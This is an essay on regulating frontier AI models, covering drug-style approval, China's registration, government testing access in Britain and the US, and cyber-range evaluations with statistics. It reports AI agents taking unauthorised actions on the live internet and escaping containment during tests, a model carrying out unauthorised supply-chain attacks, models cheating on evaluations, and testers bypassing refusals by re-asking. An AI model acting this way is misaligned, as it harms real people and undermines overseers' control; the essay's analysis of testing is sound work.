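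They judge enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk to be the biggest obstacles to approval, but don't conclude that it is impossible. Measurement of hacking ability has improved since 2024. AISI can now run the same simulated attack ten times and count how many steps a model completes. It would be harder to measure a model's willingness to deceive its operators this way.

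Governments could borrow parts of drug regulation without creating an entire agency. Regulators approve many new drugs on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour growth that they use in place of survival because it is available sooner. Testers similarly use the steps a model completes on a simulated network to estimate how well it could carry out real attacks. They should check that measure against real attacks, just as surrogate endpoints need checking against survival. Governments could collect reports of AI incidents, as they do for drug side effects. Follow-up studies are also worth copying, but with firmer deadlines. A study cited by Carpenter and Ezell found that after five years, companies had completed only 31% of their follow-up commitments on drugs approved in 2008.

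The history of American drug regulation is encouraging for people who want to start small. The law of 1906 gave officials power to inspect most drugs and remove them from sale, but not to block them beforehand. In 1916 officials tested Clark Stanley's snake oil and found that it was mainly mineral oil, and he paid a $20 fine, according to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. Review before sale came only in the 1930s, and drugmakers did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. The EU's present powers over AI models are much like those in the 1906 law, with larger fines. Carpenter's preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which is a reason to try out parts of the system. The weakness of starting small is that governments learn from accidents,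 and the worst AI accident might be irrecoverable.

### China's registration

China shows how a filing rule can turn into a licence without a change in the law. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and three other agencies brought in rules on recommendation algorithms. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people had to register it within ten working days of starting the service. The Chinese term for this registration, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, and Chinese law uses a different word for a licence.

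In April 2023 the CAC proposed that providers of generative AI should submit a security assessment before offering a service to the public. Article 17 of the final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, requires a security assessment and registration for services that can sway public opinion, but does not say that these must come before launch. In practice, Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the general public only once the regulator had cleared them, about two weeks after the measures took effect on 15 August 2023.

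Registration worked as permission because officials examined the filings. A provincial office checks the company's papers and tries out the model before the CAC decides whether to register it. The rules are vague enough that a company can't be sure it complies until it has a registration number, and officials can suspend a service that breaks them. A company could launch without a number and argue that the rules allow it, but it will need the same officials to approve its next model.

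China's tests are mostly about speech. A February 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. It must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a model can't pass by refusing everything. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the system has not closed the market.

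The measures cover services for the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model for research or uses it internally doesn't have to register. It is unclear whether publishing a model's parameters for others to download counts as offering a service.

The Cato Institute suggested in July 2026 that the United States, too, might have acquired an "FDA for AI" without formally creating one.

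### One result under four arrangements

Suppose a company has finished a new model. Testers give it access to a simulated corporate network, and it takes over the whole network without help in eight out of ten runs.

In Britain, AISI tells the company and the government's cybersecurity experts what it found. The company might add filters, sell the model only to customers it has vetted, or do nothing. Whichever it chooses, it can release the model the next day. Ministers can publicly criticise a release they think is reckless.

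In the EU, the result legally obliges the company to reduce the risk, whether an outsider or the company itself ran the test. But the company is the first to judge whether its filters are good enough, and it too can release the model the next day. If the AI Office disagrees, it can ask for documents, run its own evaluation and request a restriction. This process probably takes months, and the model may be on sale meanwhile. That may be tolerable for a closed model, which the company can still withdraw. If the company has published the parameters, a recall would stop little more than new downloads from official sites.

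Under drug-style licensing, the developer would submit the result to the regulator and wait for approval before releasing the model. The regulator might order tests of the filters, then approve the model only for people who defend networks. Anthropic chose something similar for Mythos. But the regulator would have no agreed standard for deciding whether eight runs out of ten is too many, or what would have to change before a wider release. It would also have to weigh harm to people who don't use the model, whereas a drug's risks fall mostly on the patient.

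In China, officials might never learn of the test result, because the registration tests concentrate on a chatbot's output. If they did, they could withhold the registration number without having to cite hacking as the reason. A company that published the model's parameters without running a public service might not have to deal with these officials.

### The arguments over a gate

The best argument for requiring approval before a model is released is that some harm can't be undone. Fining a company after an attack on a power grid doesn't restore the power, and a company can't pay for damage larger than its own value. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* quotes Anderljung and colleagues, who point out that governments already require licences in air travel, power generation and banking for similar reasons.

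Requiring approval before release also gives companies a stronger motive to obey than fines do. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology companies treat fines as a routine yearly expense, while a drug company that breaks the rules can't enter the market. A company may accept even a €600 million fine to get several months' head start on a competitor. If every company has to wait for approval, none loses ground to competitors by being careful. Virkkunen has said that some companies are under such competitive pressure that they may release products without enough testing.

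Governments can require tests of AI models before the science of measuring AI risk is mature. Drug testing became good partly because the law demanded it, and the FDA's standards developed alongside the science of clinical trials. A government that waits for mature tests before requiring any may wait a long time. A strict regulator also doesn't always lose business to lax ones. European drug regulation used to be looser than American regulation, and Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe moved toward the American approach.

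Opponents reply that a veto without a standard leaves the decision to officials' discretion. Companies can't prepare for a test with no written pass mark, and officials can use their power for reasons unrelated to safety. Opponents add that officials tend to be too slow, since the public will blame them for a dangerous model they approved but will seldom notice the benefits of one they delayed. Those benefits include security, because a model that helps attackers find flaws also helps defenders find them.

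Requiring approval might also entrench the largest companies. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, and a long, expensive approval process helps keep the number small. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* objects to licensing as part of an "onslaught" that also includes audits and transparency rules, but these measures have very different effects, since an audit can leave a company free to sell its product.

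Requiring a licence to release a model would also not have prevented the attacks that alarmed Brussels in 2026, because they happened during the companies' own tests, before release. The government could instead require a licence for training or internal use, but officials would then be supervising research that may never lead to a product.

These objections seem decisive against requiring a licence for every frontier model, at least until someone can say what a model must do to pass. They are weaker against a narrow approval requirement for cases where testers can measure the capability and a mistake would be permanent. Publishing the parameters of a model that can carry out serious cyber attacks is a good example, but it is also the kind of release that a single government finds hardest to control.

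### What a gate gains when open-weight models follow

AISI based its estimate of a lag of 4 to 7 months on tests of two Chinese open-weight models. It described the tests in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks in hacking and related skills, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In internal tests of open-weight models from 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

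AISI also ran the models on its simulated networks. On the network with the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from just under seven months earlier, which gives the upper end of the "4 to 7 months" range. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best even then, so its lag on long attacks is larger than the headline figure. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

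Once released, the models were also cheap to use and rarely refused tasks. A full run on the network cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When DeepSeek V4-Pro did refuse a task, the testers got round this by asking again. Both models came from China, where companies must register their chatbots before launch, which suggests that the registration requirement does little about hacking.

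The lag could easily change. AISI did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. But it also warned that open models might not soon repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A later joint test with CAISI supports that warning. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 varied benchmarks and puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train on the questions.

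Suppose a company finishes a closed model in January and a regulator holds it until April. If open-weight developers make progress on their own, they will release an equivalent model between May and August whatever the regulator does. The hold keeps criminals away from the closed model for three months, during which they would have had to get past the company's filters. It gives defenders no extra time before the unfiltered version appears. They have from January until at least May either way, and they can use the months of the hold only if the regulator gives them access to the model.

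Holding back a closed model for testing has more effect if open-weight developers train their models on its answers, a method known as distillation. A three-month hold could then delay the open model by up to three months as well. The Decoder's report raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's results. Nobody has measured how much of the progress of open models depends on distillation, so a government can't yet tell whether a hold would delay them in this way.

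It makes little sense to delay a model's release over its hacking capabilities much past the point when criminals can download an equally capable model, because the delay then restricts only people who obey the law. Such restrictions should therefore expire after a few months unless the regulator can show that comparable capabilities are not yet widely available. Defenders should have access from the first day.

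A government could apply the same pre-release requirement to open-weight models, and the EU has partly done so. Arab48 notes that an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the AI Act's duties. But the Commission can't do much about a model file on a server outside Europe, and a national requirement mainly stops that country's own developers from publishing.

AISI's figures apply only to cyber attacks. A delay of a few months would be worth less for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because a new vaccine usually takes longer to develop than a software patch.

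## Getting access to models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, but a closed model stays on its developer's computers. A government could open a customer account, but it would not get access to the model until its release, and would then have all the safeguards on and the same usage limits as other customers. Serious testing requires more access than this, and the tester depends on the developer for nearly all of it.

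### What testers need

Testers need an early version of the model some weeks before release, while the company can still fix a fault or move the launch. A later test may be just as accurate, but nobody can do much with the result. The developer may keep training the early version or change its filters, so testers also need to see the near-final version. Otherwise, they may describe a model that no customer will ever use. Some risks also arise long before launch. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, and a government tester who first saw the models in the week of release would have missed that risk.

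Besides the ordinary model, testers need a version with reduced safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 80 out of 100 hacking tasks and completes 10 of the other 20. The tester doesn't learn whether the model could do the 80 tasks it refused. A criminal who gets around the refusals, or a spy who steals the model, might be able to use it for most of them. Developers do provide versions with reduced safeguards. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's filters against hacking requests were off when AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

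Testers need enough queries and computing time because models behave inconsistently. On 28 July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to act by itself) took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. If every run carried an 8% risk and AISI had been able to do only ten, it would have had a roughly 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.92 to the power of 10). This is a simplification, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the incidents. Ten clean runs would also be weak evidence of safety because, by the usual 95% standard, they are compatible with a model that misbehaves in a quarter of all runs.

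More runs cost money, although not always a lot. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paid about $85 for a full attack on a simulated network, so a hundred runs would cost about $8,500. The total grows when testers repeat this for many tasks and several versions of a model. AISI has published a tool called optstop that keeps running tests whose estimates are still uncertain and stops those whose estimates are precise enough. Free use of the models probably matters more to CAISI than to AISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts CAISI's budget at about a tenth of AISI's and calls its funding precarious.

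Testers who don't know how a model was trained can misread both good and bad scores. A model that saw the test questions during training may be reproducing memorised answers. A model trained on transcripts of earlier safety tests may have learned to recognise such tests. The developer can check for both problems, but an outsider mostly has to guess. Knowing what the developer was trying to improve also lets testers focus their limited time on those areas.

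Testers need help from the company's engineers because a new model may need particular settings or tools to do its best, and outsiders can easily get these wrong. The model then fails a task it could have done, and the tester mistakes a configuration error for a weakness in the model. Somebody who built the model may spot the error quickly, but the company would often prefer the low score, so testers can't leave the checking to its engineers.

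The last requirement is secure premises, which the government has to provide itself. A developer that hands over a powerful model that has no safeguards needs to know that nobody will steal it from the testers. Testers also need secure premises to include the classified questions that only a government can ask.

The premises must also contain the model. After the July incident, AISI worked with GitHub, the software development platform involved, to remove what the agents had left behind. SecurityBrief UK reported that AISI is tightening the agents' internet access, adding live monitoring that can stop a run, and reviewing its tests so that containment no longer depends on the model's good behaviour. On 1 October AISI published an update on this work, including what remained to be done. A developer could fairly cite the incident as a reason for caution about sharing models with AISI, but agents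 had escaped in much the same way during OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests.

### The American agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US institute. These were the US government's first such agreements with AI companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks (ANSI, *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic*, 2024). Such memorandums usually record what the parties intend to do and can't be enforced in court.

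On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older ones to fit instructions from Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and President Trump's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* contains most of what the public knows about the terms:

- CAISI can evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research.
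- Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Testing can take place in classified environments.
- Experts from across the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, the group on AI and national security that the institute has convened since 2024.

This covers several of the needs above, at least on paper. But "frequently" means that developers sometimes don't supply such a version, and NIST did not announce how often they decline. It also did not announce a minimum number of days or runs, any right to information about training, or a consequence for a company that delivers late. Trump's June 2026 order provides for a 30-day access window, but NIST's account of the agreements includes nothing comparable.

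CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations includes state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased in May, which is good evidence that companies do share models early. But NIST included post-release assessments in the same total, and it did not say how many models the evaluations covered or how long testers had with each. Outsiders therefore can't tell from this how often CAISI saw a model in time to change anything.

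Meta, which had promised at Bletchley to cooperate on testing, is not among the five developers taking part, so Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* slightly overstated participation when it concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part. The same report notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Its leadership has also been unstable. Chris Fall, its director at the time of the announcement, had replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who was reportedly out of the job after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

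These agreements may also be less voluntary than they are described. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering a compulsory review of models before release. Anthropic had a further reason to stay on good terms with CAISI. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still running. A company in that position might hesitate to withhold a model, even though it legally can.

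### Britain's access and the "US first" request

AISI's access began with the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where 11 countries and the leading companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. In May 2024, the House of Commons science committee raised concerns about reports in Politico that AISI had been unable to get some models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The same month, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) said that AISI had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. Both accounts can be true, since AISI could have tested one model early while several companies had yet to provide theirs.

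Access had improved by June 2026, when a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister also said that "the UK is not a bystander", much as Kyle had in Munich.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners, without giving AISI access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on a Financial Times report. Some officials in London suspected that the American government had asked for this, but they had no confirmation, and Anthropic declined to comment (Financial Times, as relayed in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии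 в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model, but the reason remained unclear.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers, Politico reports* attributes the report to a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. In Mint's *White House wants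 US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners.

That reason has some merit. A model that can find flaws in American networks is dangerous to them wherever it runs, and a second set of testers means a second place from which it could escape. But Britain also has networks to protect. Two British government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in the systems they examined, and while British officials wait for the newest model, they can't look for the flaws that only it would find. Reviewing a model in one country first also leaves the other less time to test it. If the Americans finish a few days before the launch, AISI technically gets access before release but has time for almost no testing.

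Some of the coverage overstated the episode. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the request as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but Mythos 5.1 is the only model these reports identify as one AISI didn't get.

On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, AISI published a finding about GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim relies on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. The finding does not show that AISI still had access after the request became public, because the testing took place earlier. The Cabinet Office told IT Pro in early September that AISI had tested Astra the week before, ahead of its public release.

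The Astra test is harder to reconcile with the senior official's remark that American review first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Perhaps American agencies had finished testing Astra before AISI received it. OpenAI may have ignored the request, or the official may have presented a new policy as an established one. The reports don't show which explanation is right. The first best fits Politico's description of the request, because the White House had asked to go first and had not asked the companies to deny the British access permanently.

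The White House soon relented. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, naming only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed losing access more widely, which makes it hard to say exactly what they had regained. The October reports do not indicate that AISI has received Mythos 5.1.

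Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, and the Telegraph wrote that he had lobbied for the change himself. Britain thus recovered its access through diplomacy, which worked quickly but gives it no right of access to the next model. Narayan more or less admitted this when asked how long the arrangement would last. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported him saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In July, before any of this happened, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* quoted its chair warning that Britain risked losing access to such technology "at the whim of its partners".

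### Would compulsion work better?

If a developer declines to give a government access to its models, the obvious remedy is a law that requires it. The United States tried a limited version in January 2024, when the Biden administration began to apply its rule that companies report their safety tests under the Defense Production Act. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had committed to certain categories of test but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Two companies could therefore both report that they had found no serious cyber risk after doing very different amounts of work. The rule also gave officials no right to run the models and check the reports.

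Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said that the government wanted to know systems were safe before release and that companies had to "meet that bar". But the rule that made companies report their results did not define what result was good enough.

The rule lasted about a year, until Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The voluntary agreements of 2024 survived the change of president, and his administration later signed three more. Mandatory rules don't always last longer than voluntary agreements, but this one was short-lived mostly because it rested on an executive order, which the next president can cancel with a signature. A statute would have been much harder to undo. Companies and officials of both parties also saw some use in the agreements.

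In August 2026, the European Union's AI Office used its statutory powers to question more than 30 companies that had stayed out of informal talks. A tester that relies on voluntary cooperation has no way to get answers from such companies. But information is a poor substitute for access to the model, and it is unclear whether the Commission can demand a model before its release, when testers most need it.

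An advantage of voluntary access is that companies have a reason to help the testers. AISI and CAISI get models without safeguards because the companies find the results useful. Legislators could require companies to provide such models, but would struggle to write a law that made them helpful. A company that must cooperate may have its lawyers answer the questions that its engineers used to answer, and it may stop looking for faults that it would have to disclose.

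These are good reasons to keep the cooperation, but not reasons against having a legal power in reserve. A law can set a delivery date and a minimum testing period without prescribing how engineers should behave. It also protects companies that cooperate from rivals that save time by refusing. Without such a law, the developer with the most to hide has the best reason to decline, and a tester who complains too much may be given fewer models next time. A Commons committee has listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The government showed little interest in such powers in April 2026. When a member of parliament asked about compulsory independent assessments of dangerous systems, Narayan replied that Britain preferred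 to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

A law requiring access to models is much less effective when another government is blocking that access. If Britain had passed such a law before September, Anthropic could have replied that Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Britain, so Britain had no sales to block. If the American government had gone further and banned the transfer, as it did in June for foreign users of Anthropic's most capable models, the company would have faced contradictory orders. It would surely have obeyed the American government, which could enforce its order by raiding the company's offices. A country without its own frontier developers can use a law to get access to models that companies want to sell there. For models that companies keep in their home country, it has to persuade the government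 that controls them, and its best argument is probably that its testers find things the other country's testers miss.

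## Running the tests and judging the results

Once a developer hands over a model, testers have to turn a general worry about it into a number, then decide how much to trust that number. AISI's best-known test of hacking ability is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI has published enough about it for outsiders to follow the evaluation from start to finish.

### From a harm to a task

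Testing starts with a specific harm, in this case a criminal or hostile state using a model to break into an organisation's network and steal its data with little help from human hackers. "Cyber attack" alone would be too vague to test, because it covers everything from guessing a password to shutting down a power station.

The testers then need tasks that represent the harm. AISI began with public capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a hacker exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text. They are easy to score because the model either retrieves the text or doesn't. But Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that they were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use. They also test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker must chain dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built its own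 simulated networks, known as cyber ranges.

In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network. It has to find the machines, steal credentials, move from one machine to the next and finally take data from a protected database. The 32 steps fall into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), so an unfinished run still earns a score. These partial scores give AISI early warning as models improve. No model finished the attack before Mythos Preview, so a test that recorded only success or failure would have given every earlier model a zero. With partial scores, AISI could see that Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16 steps on average.

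The score also needs a human baseline, meaning the time a skilled person would take over the same task. A minister can't do much with "22 out of 32 steps" but can understand 20 hours of an expert's work. The 20 hours, given in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, is an estimate and not a timing. For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI has timed human experts on over a third and relies on experts' estimates for the rest, as it explains in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

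Even a timed baseline measures only how hard a task is for people. Models do poorly on some tasks that people finish quickly and do well on others that people find hard. So a model that completes one attack that would take a hacker 20 hours can't necessarily do every job that takes a hacker that long.

### Getting the best out of a model

Elicitation is the work testers do to get the best performance they can from a model. If they do too little, a more patient criminal will find capabilities they missed. AISI runs the model inside a program that lets it enter commands on a machine with a standard set of hacking tools, read the output and decide what to do next. When the record of a run grows too long for the model to process at once, the program condenses the earlier parts.

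The testers also capped each run on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so it would probably have done better with a higher one. A success rate therefore applies only to a model with a particular token limit and particular tools, and a company could make the same model look fairly harmless by stopping every run early.

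AISI needs to keep test conditions the same to track progress over time. It caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens, although it knows this understates what the newest models can do. Without the cap, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task at which they begin to fail. With the cap, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

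The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A more serious problem is that AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completes all six every time, even with the cap, so AISI needs longer tasks more than better statistics.

Testers also have to read what the model did, whether it succeeded or failed. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by a route the designers didn't intend may lack the skill they wanted to measure. Mythos Preview at first failed on Cooling Tower, a second range about industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. AISI therefore learned little about how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

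### Three runs in ten

In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed all of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had done so in 6 of 10. Ten runs of each version are too few to establish that the success rate had doubled.

Ten runs can't support that. A model that succeeds 45% of the time in the long run has about a one in six chance of succeeding exactly three times in ten, and about the same chance of succeeding exactly six times. A tester who sees either result therefore needs to state the range of long-run rates that would fit it. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate that range for small samples:

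(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of runs that succeeded, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. For 3 successes in 10, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11 to 60%. For 6 in 10, it gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31 to 83%, so a true rate of 50% would fit both results.

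Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it helps to test the difference directly. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would have got six or more of those nine successes by chance about 18% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. At the $85 it paid per run with older closed models, that would cost about $3,600 per version, though newer models may cost more.

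The newer version was probably stronger. It completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 runs, and the average number of steps also points to an improvement. The three extra complete runs elsewhere add little evidence.

The same caution applies to ranking companies. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, while AISI's May post reports 3. Digital Watch also reports that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on expert-level hacking puzzles by 71.4% to 68.6%, but AISI's April post gave Mythos Preview 73% on expert-level tasks. The two figures for Mythos Preview may come from different sets of tasks, but they differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8-point gap between the two companies' models.

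### Telling ministers and the developer

Next, AISI has to put the result into words. It wrote that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had been given access to the network. These qualifications matter because the simulated network had no security team or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI added that it couldn't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. A minister who hears only that an AI took over a company network might order an emergency response to a threat AISI has not found.

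The developer needs a more detailed report than the public does, because its engineers have to reproduce a fault before they can fix it, and for that they need the exact steps that led to it. Publishing those steps would help attackers, so there is good reason to leave them out of the public version. The number of runs, the budget and the state of the safeguards would help attackers much less, and AISI usually publishes them.

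Ministers may also see results before the public does. AISI shared its newest findings with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before he spoke about human control of AI on 30 November 2026, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI published the findings the next day.

### A harder network

Those findings came from a new test, because the old one, The Last Ones, could no longer separate the best models. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were nearly completing it, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI spent five months building the new test, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The designers of The Last Ones planted weaknesses for the model to find, but according to AISI's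 *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy has no intentionally planted route.

The model had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password in the fictional company's research department. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

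| Model | Network | Complete runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The intervals for Zero Energy are fairly narrow because every run ended the same way. They account only for chance variation between runs. This supports the conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra would nearly always beat this network, but the intervals don't measure how closely the network resembles a real one.

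It differed in several ways that helped the model. A mistake in the router settings let the model reach internal systems that it should have had to break into first. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC had reviewed the design, but AISI's own checks missed this mistake. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no security team was present to notice the attack and that the software lacked the latest patches.

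AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The phrase fairly describes the models' skill, since better tools or a human partner might have improved their results. But it is misleading about the threat, because a real company might have the defences that AISI left out.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he is worried because many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

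AISI had expected no public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. A test that takes five months to build may be out of date by the time it is finished, so an institute has to start on the next test before the current one seems too easy.

Comparisons between models from different countries need extra care. Testers who download a Chinese open-weight model usually have no advice from its developer, so they may miss some of what it can do. CAISI also works for a government that wants American models to be ahead, which is a reason to check its joint finding with AISI that Kimi K3 trails American models. Britain's participation makes bias less likely, but testers without the developer's advice could still miss some of the model's capabilities.

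### Chemistry, biology and safeguards

Testers can let a model carry out a full attack on a simulated network. Tests in chemistry and biology have to use safer substitutes, because nobody can let a novice make a real biological weapon to see whether a model helps. The AI Security Institute has models answer open-ended scientific questions, write laboratory protocols and diagnose failed experiments. By December 2025, models were outperforming PhD-level experts at all three tasks.

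This is weaker evidence than a completed network attack. Much laboratory skill is manual, and someone who learns from a model why a cell culture died may still be unable to keep the next one alive. Studies that put novices in a laboratory test something closer to the harm. DSIT, the department that runs AISI, says in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that models are helping non-experts succeed at lab work that would once have been beyond them. The lab work in these studies has to be harmless, so someone must judge how much success at it reveals about the ability to make a weapon.

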